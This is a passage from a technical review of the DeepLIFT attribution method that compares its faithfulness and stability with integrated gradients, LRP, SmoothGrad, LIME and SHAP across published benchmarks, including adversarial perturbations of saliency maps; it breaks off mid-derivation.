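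This benchmark therefore measures something different from the others. DeepLIFT can score low because it misdescribed the network, or because it correctly showed that the network uses the background. Clark and colleagues argue that people often expect highlighted features to be related to the outcome, for instance when a doctor looks for signs of a disease, and that an attribution misleads them if it highlights a suppressor. This is a good reason not to assume that the features DeepLIFT highlights are related to the outcome, but it is weaker evidence that its attributions are unfaithful to the network.

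The same issue helps explain why DeepLIFT did so well on simulated EEG. The noise there was also correlated, because each noise source reached many electrodes, so a network could remove it by subtracting one electrode from another. In the timing and frequency tests, the planted answer included every electrode for as long as the signal lasted, so an electrode used only to cancel noise during that time still counted as correct. DeepLIFT fell behind Grad-CAM in the location test, which did compare electrodes.

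None of these later studies tested the RevealCancel rule directly. Captum's DeepLIFT uses Rescale, and DeepSHAP treats one-input activations the same way. Several of the studies' tasks depend on combinations of features, as the joint DNA task does, so RevealCancel might have given different results, particularly on XOR. The evidence that RevealCancel outperforms IG still comes only from the simulation by the group that invented the rule.

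### Do removal tests agree with the planted answers?

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether removal tests rank attribution methods in the same order as their planted answers do. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Test | White pixels only | Several colors, no response to unfamiliar colors | Several colors, with that response |
|---|---|---|---|
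| Insertion | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-$n$ | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The adapted tests for the white-pixel network compare the output from one step to the next, because removing 30 white pixels at once leaves the remainder unchanged. With this change, the agreement was almost perfect. It was much weaker for several colors, and weakest when black fill pixels activated the units for unfamiliar colors.

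In that last condition, DeepSHAP ranked fifth of eight methods on the pixels that truly supported the answer, second on deletion and last on insertion. Its summed scores correlated negatively with the changes in output under Sensitivity-$n$, as one would expect from a method that had many of the signs reversed. These rank correlations are rough because they cover only eight methods, but they show that the same attributions can look good or bad depending on whether a removal test starts from the full image or an empty one.

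## Does removing DeepLIFT's top-ranked inputs change the prediction most?

Removal tests don't require data in which the important inputs are known in advance, so researchers can run them on networks trained on real photographs and medical scans. On convolutional networks, removing DeepLIFT's top-ranked inputs usually changes the prediction more than removing those ranked highest by saliency or integrated gradients. But tuned versions of LRP did better than DeepLIFT in the most careful comparison, and DeepLIFT's performance also depends on which of its rules is used, the reference input and the size of the pieces removed.

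### Turning an 8 into a 3

In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of MNIST test digits correctly. They then erased pixels from images of one digit, such as an 8, to shift the network's answer toward another, such as a 3 or a 6. To choose the pixels, they subtracted each pixel's score for the new class from its score for the original class:

$$S_i^{\text{diff}}=S_{i,8}-S_{i,3}.$$

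A pixel with a high value supports an 8 more than a 3. The experiment erased the pixels with the highest positive values, up to 157 of the 784 (20%), and measured how much the log-odds of a 3 against an 8 rose. It used 1,000 images for each digit conversion.

DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule raised the log-odds most. Integrated gradients (IG) and gradient × input performed about as well as each other, and guided backpropagation did badly. DeepLIFT did worse when Shrikumar and colleagues used Rescale instead of RevealCancel on various layers.

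RevealCancel's lead may come from hidden units that output zero. Suppose a unit that supports the answer "3" computes $\max(0,a-b)$. In an image of an 8, the right strokes, which a 3 also has, give $a=3$, and the left strokes, which a 3 lacks, give $b=5$. The unit outputs 0, and with a reference of zero, Rescale, IG and gradient × input all give both groups of strokes a score of 0. RevealCancel gives the right strokes +1.5 and the left strokes −1.5, so it selects the left strokes for erasure. Erasing them raises the unit's output from 0 to 3.

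Shrikumar and colleagues computed IG with 5 and with 10 steps and got similar results, so too few steps probably don't explain why it trailed. Because IG behaved similarly to gradient × input, they inferred that saturation is uncommon on MNIST. If so, RevealCancel's lead has little to do with the zero-gradient problem that DeepLIFT was designed to solve. The result is also weak evidence about software that offers only Rescale, such as Captum.

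Erasing pixels by setting them to zero was fair to DeepLIFT, IG and gradient × input, because zero was the reference for the first two and is built into the third. Guided backpropagation was at a disadvantage because it discards negative gradients, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out. It can also give high scores to black pixels, which are already zero, so erasing them changes nothing.

### Brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis

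In *Investigation of Deep-Learning-Driven Identification of Multiple Sclerosis Patients Based on Susceptibility-Weighted Images*, Lopatina, Ropele and colleagues (2020) trained a network with five convolutional layers to distinguish patients from healthy people, using a type of magnetic resonance imaging that is sensitive to iron. Half of the 132 participants provided the training images and the other half provided the 66 test images, with equal numbers of patients and healthy people in each set. The network was 94% accurate on the scans used for the removal test.

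The group compared DeepLIFT (RevealCancel rule), LRP (ε rule, $\varepsilon=1$) and saliency by AOPC, the average drop in the classification score. At each step, they replaced the ten highest-ranked 10 × 10 pixel regions with random values. After 13 steps, they had replaced 34.5% of the image.

DeepLIFT and LRP both did much better than saliency, which still did better than a random order. DeepLIFT was slightly ahead of LRP after the first few steps, so Lopatina and colleagues chose it for the rest of their analysis. DeepLIFT's heatmaps for individual people mainly highlighted veins and the tissue next to them.

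The small lead over LRP is weak evidence that DeepLIFT is better. The group compared average curves from only 66 images and a single network. They also picked the rule for each method because it gave less noisy heatmaps, and another value of $\varepsilon$ might have put LRP ahead.

The large gap between DeepLIFT and saliency is easier to explain, because saliency ignores the sign of an input's effect. Suppose a linear model has two pixels with the value 1 and weights of 2 and −3. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output by 2, and zeroing the second raises it by 3. DeepLIFT scores the pixels +2 and −3, so the test removes the first pixel first and the output falls. Saliency scores them 2 and 3, so the test removes the second pixel first and the output rises.

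Saliency also ignores how far each pixel is from the fill value, which puts it at a disadvantage in tests that replace pixels. The random fill doesn't remove this disadvantage, because in a linear model, replacing a pixel with random values changes the output by the same amount on average as replacing it with their mean.

### A comparison with confidence intervals

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) introduces a new family of attribution methods based on game theory and compares it with many existing ones. The researchers tested DeepLIFT-Rescale on two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They tuned the methods on 50 images and tested them on 565 others from the same 50 classes.

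They measured faithfulness with two removal tests, both based on the network's logits:

- **Pixel flipping** replaces about 1% of the image at a time, starting with the highest-scored pixels. The result is the average logit of the target class over roughly the first 20% of removals. A separate version covers the first 5%.
- **Selectivity** adds up the scores in squares of 39 × 39 pixels and replaces whole squares in order. The result is the area under the curve of the target logit.

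Both tests used the image's average color as the fill. The researchers also measured stability by taking 200 of the test images and adding noise of up to ±0.2 to each one 50 times. They recorded the largest change in the attribution map relative to the size of the original map.

The table shows a selection of methods. For methods with adjustable settings, it shows the version that was most faithful on the tuning images. Lower values are better in every column.

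| Method | Pixel flipping, VGG-16 | Pixel flipping, ResNet-50 | Selectivity, VGG-16 | Selectivity, ResNet-50 | Largest change, VGG-16 | Largest change, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 10.96 | 5.91 | 6.47 | 5.03 | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.89 | 5.82 | 6.44 | 4.95 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 9.32 | 5.29 | 6.05 | 4.52 | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.24 | 5.19 | 5.77 | 4.49 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
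| LRP (ε rule) | 8.17 | 4.91 | 5.49 | 4.28 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| LRP (γ rule) | 7.89 | 4.43 | 5.08 | 3.93 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.47 | 6.15 | 5.64 | 4.34 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 12.62 | 5.99 | 5.79 | 4.76 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.82 | 5.81 | 6.14 | 4.73 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input, and LRP's γ rule gives extra weight to positive contributions.

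DeepLIFT beat saliency and IG on both removal tests and both networks. On ResNet-50, its 95% confidence interval for pixel flipping was 5.15 to 5.43, compared with 5.68 to 5.95 for IG and 5.78 to 6.04 for saliency. These intervals don't overlap, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance in which test images were selected. Both versions of LRP did better than DeepLIFT.

DeepLIFT and SmoothGrad were close. DeepLIFT did better over the first 5% of removals, scoring 13.05 against 14.12 on VGG-16 and 5.97 against 6.06 on ResNet-50 (lower is better). SmoothGrad did better over the first 20% and on selectivity, although the intervals on ResNet-50 overlap. DeepLIFT's advantage is that it needs less computation, because SmoothGrad computed 50 gradients per image.

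DeepLIFT was less stable than SmoothGrad, whose averaging is meant to reduce the effect of noise. It was also slightly less stable than IG, with an average change of 0.95 versus 0.92 on VGG-16 and 1.00 versus 0.95 on ResNet-50. The confidence intervals for the largest change overlap on both networks, so the difference between DeepLIFT and IG is much less certain than DeepLIFT's lead on the removal tests.

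### Why did integrated gradients fall so far behind?

On pixel flipping with VGG-16, DeepLIFT's score was 1.64 lower than saliency's and 2.57 lower than IG's. On ResNet-50, it was 0.62 lower than saliency's and 0.53 lower than IG's. The larger gap with IG on VGG-16 is unexpected. DeepLIFT and IG both estimate contributions, and Ancona and colleagues found that the Rescale rule usually tracked IG closely, so one would expect DeepLIFT to beat saliency by a wide margin and IG by a narrow one.

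The gap between DeepLIFT and saliency may have been smaller than usual because the researchers took the absolute value of every method's scores before ranking the pixels. In the example with weights of 2 and −3, DeepLIFT's scores become 2 and 3, the same as saliency's, so both methods rank the wrong pixel first. Taking absolute values treats all methods alike, but it discards the sign of each score, which DeepLIFT provides and saliency doesn't.

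The gap to IG may come from IG's reference, which was a black image, while the test replaced pixels with the image's average color. IG gives a black pixel a score of zero, but changing that pixel to the average color can alter the prediction a lot. Saliency doesn't multiply by the difference from black, so it can still give the pixel a high score. This could explain why IG did even worse than saliency on VGG-16.

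The paper's list of methods doesn't give a color for DeepLIFT's reference. If the researchers kept Captum's default of zero, the reference was probably close to grey, because these networks normally receive images shifted so that zero is the average color of the training images. That would be much closer to the fill than black is, so DeepLIFT's lead over IG would be partly because its reference matched the test better.

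More steps probably wouldn't have helped IG. The researchers tried 20, 50, 100 and 300 steps, and 20 gave the most faithful results on the VGG-16 tuning images. They didn't try another reference. Running IG and DeepLIFT with the same reference would show how much of the gap between them comes from the methods themselves.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), an older comparison, found a smaller difference. It measured insertion, where higher scores are better, and deletion, where lower scores are better. The deletion test replaced pixels with black.

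| Method | Insertion: MNIST | Insertion: CIFAR | Insertion: ImageNet | Deletion: MNIST | Deletion: CIFAR | Deletion: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.976 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.120 | 0.127 | 0.014 |
| LRP (ε rule) | 0.976 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.120 | 0.127 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.973 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.126 | 0.148 | 0.029 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.979 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.135 | 0.153 | 0.033 |
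| LIME | 0.807 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.388 | 0.221 | 0.051 |

DeepLIFT scored better than IG in all six columns, but usually by a small margin. Scores varied far more from image to image than between the two methods. On ImageNet insertion, the spread across images was about 0.2 for each method, while their averages differed by 0.01.

DeepLIFT and LRP's ε rule were almost identical, as one would expect for ReLU networks with a zero reference and small biases.

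### How much does tuning matter?

The 2021 scores were almost identical, but LRP's ε rule beat DeepLIFT in *Playing the Network Backward*. One reason is that LRP's $\varepsilon$ could be tuned. A large $\varepsilon$ shrinks the relevance passed back through units with weak input, which can remove noise. The researchers tried seven values from 0.01 to 2. On VGG-16, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 1 improved the pixel-flipping result from 8.61 to 8.17. That 0.44 improvement is more than a third of LRP's total lead over DeepLIFT.

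The amount of tuning varied a great deal between methods:

| Method | Settings tried on each convolutional network |
|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, LIME, KernelSHAP | 1 each |
| SmoothGrad | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 |
| LRP (ε rule) | 7 |
| LRP (γ rule) | 30 |
| The paper's main new method | 544 |

DeepLIFT has no direct equivalent of $\varepsilon$, but the researchers could have varied its reference or tried RevealCancel. The comparison therefore shows that standard DeepLIFT-Rescale trailed tuned LRP, but not how well a tuned DeepLIFT would do.

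The multiple sclerosis study suggests the rule may matter. It also used LRP with $\varepsilon=1$, but there DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did slightly better. RevealCancel might explain the difference, but the studies also differed in their networks, images, fill and use of signed scores. Only the MNIST test compared RevealCancel and Rescale on the same network, and RevealCancel did better.

### How does DeepLIFT compare with LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion?

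On the two ImageNet networks, DeepLIFT clearly beat LIME and KernelSHAP at pixel flipping, but its advantage was smaller on selectivity, and LIME scored better on VGG-16 (5.79 against DeepLIFT's 6.05, where lower is better). The size of the removed pieces probably explains the difference. LIME and KernelSHAP divided each image into about 80 superpixels and gave every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so they couldn't identify the most important pixels within one. A good pixel-flipping score depends on identifying those pixels. This loss of detail matters less for selectivity, which removes whole squares.

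Grad-CAM's coarse maps also did much worse than DeepLIFT's at pixel flipping but better on selectivity, on both networks. DeepLIFT's lead over coarse methods at pixel flipping may therefore arise partly because removing scattered pixels makes the image unlike those the network was trained on.

The 2021 survey's results are broadly similar. On ImageNet, DeepLIFT beat LIME on deletion but lost to it on insertion, 0.28 to 0.34. Inserting a whole superpixel may give the network a recognizable part of the object, while inserting the same number of scattered pixels may not. RISE, which tests many random masks and averages the masks, weighted by the network's output, ranked first overall, ahead of DeepLIFT and LRP. A perturbation method can therefore beat DeepLIFT if the user is willing to run the network many times.

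The perturbation methods in the 2026 comparison needed far more computation than DeepLIFT. LIME used 1,000 altered copies of each image, and KernelSHAP used about 2,200 (2,048 plus twice the number of superpixels). DeepLIFT needs two forward passes and one backward pass. On a vision transformer in the same paper, KernelSHAP took 6.71 seconds per image, while an ordinary gradient took 0.02 seconds.

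Scoring single pixels instead of superpixels makes the comparison with DeepLIFT fairer but takes more computation. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee repeated the 8-to-3 test with KernelSHAP, LIME and two versions of DeepLIFT. They adapted LIME to score single pixels and gave LIME and KernelSHAP 50,000 samples each. They concluded that methods closer to the true Shapley values perform better, which favors KernelSHAP over DeepLIFT and the newer DeepLIFT over the original.

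In that test, however, both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalized version of the network's last linear layer, while KernelSHAP and LIME explained the model's output. So a difference between their results can't be attributed to the methods alone.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) later found the opposite order for DeepSHAP, the version of DeepLIFT that averages over references. The test used a convolutional network whose features fed a set of decision trees, and the combined model identified handwritten zeros with 99.8% accuracy. The researchers removed pixels with positive scores, which should lower the output, and pixels with negative scores, which should raise it.

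DeepSHAP beat KernelSHAP and LIME, even though those two methods used 100,000 samples each. It performed about as well as IME, another method that estimates Shapley values by sampling, and was about ten times faster than the perturbation methods. KernelSHAP's maps resembled those of DeepSHAP and IME for some images but not for others. Sampling error may be one reason for the differences, since 100,000 samples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of 784 pixels.

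Averaging over references doesn't always improve the results enough to justify the extra computation. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) compared DeepSHAP with ordinary DeepLIFT image by image and found very similar average scores. DeepSHAP scored better on 60–80% of ImageNet images by most measures, but DeepLIFT scored better on most MNIST images. This may be because black is a natural reference for a digit on a black background, while no single color is equally suitable for photographs.

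The 2026 comparison did not include plain occlusion. If occlusion uses the same fill as the test, no method can beat it on the first removal, because it has already measured the effect of removing each feature alone. That advantage can shrink as more features are removed, as Ancona and colleagues found with larger sets of features. Scoring every pixel of a 224 × 224 image separately would take 50,177 forward passes.

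## Are DeepLIFT's scores stable under small input changes?

Under ordinary noise, DeepLIFT's scores are usually more stable than those of LIME and SHAP and slightly less stable than those of IG. But an attacker can change a DeepLIFT map without changing the prediction by altering the image in ways too small to see.

Two nearly identical inputs can get different scores for three reasons. The method may rely on random samples, which vary from run to run. The input may contain random noise, such as measurement error. Or someone may have made a small change to the input specifically to alter the explanation. Stability studies often don't separate the first two, which makes DeepLIFT's stability advantage over LIME and SHAP hard to interpret.

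### Different scores for the same input

LIME and KernelSHAP estimate their scores from a random sample of masks, so they can give different scores when they explain the same input twice. The alarm network gives an idea of how large this error can be. A simple way to estimate Shapley values is to draw random orders of the features and average what each feature adds. The first detector adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. Over $M$ random orders, its estimated score therefore has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of

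$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt M}.$$

The sampling error is 0.1 for 25 orders and 0.01 for 2,500, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many orders. LIME and KernelSHAP fit a regression instead, but their sampling error shrinks at roughly the same rate.

DeepLIFT's scores have sampling noise only when the reference is random, as when a user reshuffles a DNA sequence for each run or DeepSHAP draws new references. Reusing the same references removes the variation between runs, but the scores still depend on which references the user kept.

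Sampling noise can dominate a stability test. Suppose the true scores have variance $V$ across the features, and each run adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Even if the change in the input has no effect on the true scores, the correlation between the two sets of estimates will be only about

$$\rho=\frac{V}{V+\sigma^2}.$$

If the noise is as large as the real differences between features, the correlation is ½ no matter how small the input change is. Researchers can check for this by computing the scores twice on the unchanged input.

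### DeepLIFT, LIME and SHAP on tabular data

In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) compared the three methods on neural networks for five classification tasks, with 9 to 16 features each. Their main aim was to combine explanations from several kinds of model, and they used this comparison to choose a method for the neural network.

They generated about 100 neighbors for each test input. To keep the neighbors realistic, they moved numerical features about 5% of the way toward a typical example from a nearby cluster. Each categorical feature had a 5% chance of taking that example's value. They discarded neighbors that the network put in a different class, and averaged the rank correlation between the original scores and each neighbor's scores:

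$$\hat R(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{\tilde x\in\mathcal N}\rho\big(\phi(x),\phi(\tilde x)\big).$$

The table shows the averages over the test inputs, as percentages. A value of 100 means that the ranking of the features never changed.

| Dataset | DeepLIFT | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 85.0 | 17.8 | 13.5 |
| Bank marketing | 78.7 | 33.1 | 10.3 |
| HELOC (credit) | 84.2 | 22.8 | 9.3 |
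| Cancer | 98.4 | 56.1 | 17.3 |
| White wine | 93.0 | 54.0 | 36.1 |

DeepLIFT's scores were by far the most stable on every dataset. Vascotto and colleagues concluded that LIME and SHAP were too unstable to include in their combined explanation. They also say DeepLIFT behaved more consistently than other methods for neural networks in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures for IG or LRP.

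### Did LIME and SHAP have too few samples?

Sampling noise could explain much of this gap. If it were the only reason SHAP's correlation on the Adult data was as low as 0.135, the noise variance would be about 6.4 times the variance of the true scores. Using 100 times as many samples would then raise the correlation to about 0.94, above DeepLIFT's 0.85. Vascotto and colleagues don't report how many samples they used or how much the scores varied when the input stayed the same.

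The white wine data make it less certain that a shortage of masks explains SHAP's low result. The data have nine features, so only 510 masks keep some features and remove others. KernelSHAP often uses more than 2,000 samples, which is enough to cover all of these masks and calculate the Shapley values exactly for a given set of references. If the study used KernelSHAP this way, the low result must have another cause. The references may have changed between runs, or SHAP and DeepLIFT may have explained different outputs, such as a probability and a logit.

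Theory also gives little reason to expect such unstable Shapley values. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, studied methods that remove features and measure the effect, assuming that the methods are computed exactly. They assume a network whose output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs:

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

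They proved that the same limit holds after any set of features has been replaced with fixed reference values or with values drawn from the data independently of the remaining features. Each Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs. If the input moves by $\delta$, the two outputs can each change by at most $L\|\delta\|$, so

$$|\phi_i(x+\delta)-\phi_i(x)|\le 2L\,\|\delta\|.$$

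The ranking can still change a lot if many scores are nearly tied or if $L$ is large. The limit is also weaker when the replacement values depend on the features that remain, because a small change in one feature can then alter the likely values of the others. But a correlation near 0.1 after such a small input change is more likely to come from how the researchers ran SHAP than from Shapley values themselves.

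So the comparison is a good reason to prefer DeepLIFT to LIME or SHAP when the sampling budget is limited, but it doesn't show that exact Shapley values are less stable than DeepLIFT's scores.

### Best on one measure and worst on another

A 2024 comparison of five methods, repeated 100 times on each of two datasets, adds evidence that random sampling matters. The table gives the average results. The two SHAP-type methods are GradientSHAP and Shapley value sampling.

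| Method | Determination, data I | Determination, data II | Infidelity, data I | Infidelity, data II | Sensitivity, data I | Sensitivity, data II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.236 | 0.174 | 0.0040 | 0.0041 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.129 | 0.0035 | 0.0033 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.223 | 0.146 | 0.0028 | 0.0029 | 142 | 145 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.183 | 0.126 | 0.0037 | 0.0036 | 21,809 | 24,776 |
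| LIME | 0.107 | 0.101 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 922 | 435 |

Determination measures predictive power, and higher is better. The name suggests a coefficient of determination, or $R^2$, the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. Lower is better for infidelity (the error in forecasting output changes) and sensitivity (how much the scores change after a small input change).

The two methods without random sampling, DeepLIFT and IG, had sensitivities below 10, while the three that use random samples had sensitivities above 100. GradientSHAP's sensitivity was almost 8,000 times as high as IG's on the first dataset. This comparison is especially informative because GradientSHAP is similar to IG but uses random points and references.

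That ratio shouldn't be taken literally. It's unclear from the tables whether the sensitivity values are absolute changes, which depend on the size of a method's scores, or relative changes, which can be very large when the original scores are near zero. A few extreme runs also seem to dominate the averages. On the first dataset, GradientSHAP's standard deviation was 41,842, almost twice its mean, and LIME's was more than five times its mean.

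IG's lead over DeepLIFT varied much less, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.2 around means of 2.8 and 7.5. The lead could still come from differences in score size or reference inputs.

DeepLIFT was best on determination and worst on infidelity, which is possible because the two measures reward different things. Consider a model with one feature that has leveled off and one with a small, steady effect:

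$$f(x_1,x_2)=\big(1-e^{-5x_1}\big)+0.1\,x_2.$$

At $(1,1)$, with a zero reference, DeepLIFT gives the features scores of 0.993 and 0.1, correctly attributing most of the output to $x_1$. The gradients are 0.034 and 0.1, so $x_2$ ranks first. But if $x_1$ falls by 0.1, the output falls by about 0.004. The predicted fall is 0.099 using DeepLIFT's multiplier and 0.003 using the gradient. The gradient therefore scores better on an infidelity test with small changes, even though DeepLIFT better explains the whole difference from the reference.

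LIME had the best infidelity score and the worst determination score on both datasets, possibly because its regression minimizes a squared error similar to infidelity.

DeepLIFT's lead on determination was small compared with the variation between runs. On the first dataset, it beat Shapley value sampling by 0.013, while the standard deviations were 0.114 and 0.144. If the runs were independent, that gap could easily be due to chance, though the 0.028 gap on the second dataset is less likely to be. On infidelity, DeepLIFT was only slightly worse than GradientSHAP, but the gap between DeepLIFT and LIME was much clearer.

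### When do DeepLIFT's scores jump?

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, examined stability mathematically. They propose four conditions, or axioms, for reliable explanations:

- **Small perturbations.** A small change in the input should cause only a small change in the scores.
- **Redundant features.** When two features carry the same information, merging them should leave the explanation consistent.
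- **Model updates.** A small change in the network's weights should cause only a small change in the scores.
- **Data shifts.** A small change in the distribution of inputs should cause only a small change in the average scores.

They concluded that DeepLIFT satisfies all except the condition on redundant features, as long as no unit crosses an activation boundary, such as the point where a ReLU switches on or off. Their argument is that each ReLU behaves linearly between boundaries, so DeepLIFT multiplies the difference from the reference by a fixed matrix $M$:

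$$\phi(x)=M(x-x^0).$$

This step is wrong for the Rescale rule. In the alarm network, the multiplier for each detector is ½ at $(1,1)$, and the hidden unit stays off when the input moves to $(1.1,1.1)$. A fixed matrix would give each detector a score of 0.55, but DeepLIFT still gives each one ½ because their scores have to add up to 1. The conclusion about small perturbations still holds, because the multiplier changes gradually as long as the unit's input doesn't pass through its reference value at the boundary.

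A single ReLU shows what can happen when it does:

$$y=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad \text{reference }(0,0).$$

At $(5,\,4.99)$ the unit is barely on, and Rescale gives the features scores of +5 and −4.99. At $(5,\,5.01)$ the unit is off and both scores drop to 0, although the output changes by only 0.01. IG's scores jump in the same way because the gradient is constant along each path. RevealCancel's scores, which equal the Shapley values here, change only from +2.505 and −2.495 to +2.5 and −2.5.

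Rescale's scores jump in this example because the unit's input is 0 on the reference. If a bias makes that reference input 1, the slope at input $z$ is 1 when the unit is on and $1/(1-z)$ when it is off. Both slopes equal 1 at $z=0$, so the scores don't jump, although the ordinary gradient still falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT can therefore be more stable than saliency at many boundaries, especially when the hidden units' inputs are not 0 on the reference. Max pooling can still cause a jump if DeepLIFT gives all the credit to the largest input and a small change makes a different input the largest.

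The failure on redundant features is less of a problem than it sounds. Sengupta and colleagues use a linear model with two identical features and different weights, such as

$$f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+x_2,\qquad x_1=x_2=2.$$

With a zero reference, DeepLIFT gives scores of 6 and 2, as would IG and Shapley values, but by their argument the scores should be equal. The scores of 6 and 2 correctly describe the network, since setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 6 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 2. Equal scores would be worse for explaining how the network uses its inputs, though they might better explain which physical quantity matters.

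In an experiment with a duplicated motion-sensor reading, DeepLIFT scored the original 0.38 and the copy 0.36. Sengupta and colleagues consider this split a weakness, although in their proof they criticize DeepLIFT for not splitting credit equally.

### Measured reliability scores

Sengupta and colleagues measure stability by drift, $\Delta$, the average distance between the original scores and the scores after the input is changed. They convert drift to a reliability score of $1/(1+\Delta)$, which is 1 when the scores don't change. The results on synthetic data with known causes were as follows.

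| Method | Input noise | Redundant features | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

DeepLIFT came just behind IG on all three tests and slightly ahead of DeepSHAP. The gaps under input noise were only 0.01, and random scores reached 0.75, so these results are weak evidence for ranking the methods.

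The group's results on real data are harder to interpret. In the table of drift values, the input-noise results on brain recordings are 0.9976 for DeepLIFT, 0.9968 for IG and 0.9488 for DeepSHAP. On smartphone motion data, they are 0.9944, 0.9966 and 0.7551, respectively. These values would make DeepSHAP the most stable of the three. But the same table lists a drift of −0.2885 for DeepSHAP under model updates on the motion data, and an average distance can't be negative. If some columns contain a similarity score, DeepSHAP would be the least stable. DeepLIFT and IG are nearly tied under either reading.

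The group's own method, MCIR, has a drift of exactly zero throughout, but Sengupta and colleagues state that this is true by construction.

### Perturbations designed to change the explanation

Random noise shows how scores behave in ordinary use, but not how much they could change in the worst case. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to an image that would alter the attribution map as much as possible without altering the predicted class:

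$$\max_{\delta}\;D\big(\phi(x),\phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\text{ for every }i\text{, with the same predicted class.}$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the maps. They designed three attacks, each with its own version of $D$:

- **Top-$k$** lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest.
- **Mass-center** moves the center of the highlighted area as far as possible.
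- **Targeted** moves the scores onto a region that the attacker chooses.

Each attack takes 300 small steps in the direction that increases $D$. Finding that direction requires differentiating the attribution map, which already depends on the network's derivatives. A ReLU's second derivative is zero on both sides of its boundary, so it can't be used to find the direction. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs with the smooth softplus function while designing the perturbation, then tested the perturbation on the original ReLU network.

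The researchers attacked saliency, IG and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. They also used CIFAR-10 images and a convolutional network with 73% accuracy. DeepLIFT and IG used the same reference, which was the average training image for CIFAR-10 and the average color for ImageNet. IG used 100 steps. For every method, the researchers took the absolute values of the scores and divided them by their total, so a change in the scores' overall size couldn't count as a successful attack.

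They measured the damage by the rank correlation between the two maps and by how many of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000. For comparison, they raised or lowered each pixel at random by $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=8$, a small change on the usual 0–255 scale, this random noise kept on average less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000 for all three methods. The top-$k$ and mass-center attacks were far more effective than random noise.

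After one targeted attack, SqueezeNet still classified the image as a trailer truck, but all three methods highlighted a cloud above the truck. The attacks didn't significantly change the network's confidence, so a user who looked only at the prediction would see no sign of them.

Integrated gradients (IG) was the hardest method to attack on both datasets. Ghorbani and colleagues described DeepLIFT and saliency as especially vulnerable to dramatic manipulation. IG was also slightly more stable than DeepLIFT in the 2026 comparison on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, though that comparison used random noise rather than attacks.

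One likely reason for IG's advantage is that its path starts at a fixed reference. Changing the input by $\delta$ moves the midpoint of the path by only $\delta/2$ and doesn't move the start. Sengupta and colleagues show that if the network's gradient can change by at most $K\|\delta\|$, IG's average gradient can change by at most $K\|\delta\|/2$. DeepLIFT also uses a fixed reference, but it calculates a separate slope for each unit and multiplies the slopes through the layers, so small changes in several slopes may add up.

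### Why can such small changes move the map?

The attacks depend on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the input moves. For a small change $\delta$,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes when units switch on or off.

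Ghorbani and colleagues explain why images are especially vulnerable with a model that applies one nonlinear function to a weighted sum, $f(x)=g(w^\top x)$. If each pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the relative change in the gradient is

$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)},$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. With 10,000 pixels and weights of +0.01 or −0.01, this sum is 100. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their typical effect is 100 times smaller. This helps explain why designed attacks do so much better than random noise, and why the larger ImageNet images were easier to attack than those from CIFAR-10.

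The model leaves out one important part of the attack. Its gradient always points in the direction of $w$, so a perturbation can change the size of the scores but not their ranking or their shares of the total. The map can shift between regions only if the network has at least two units that respond to different parts of the image. Suppose unit $a$ responds to the left half, unit $b$ responds to the right half, and the output is

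$$f=\tfrac12a^2+\tfrac12b^2.$$

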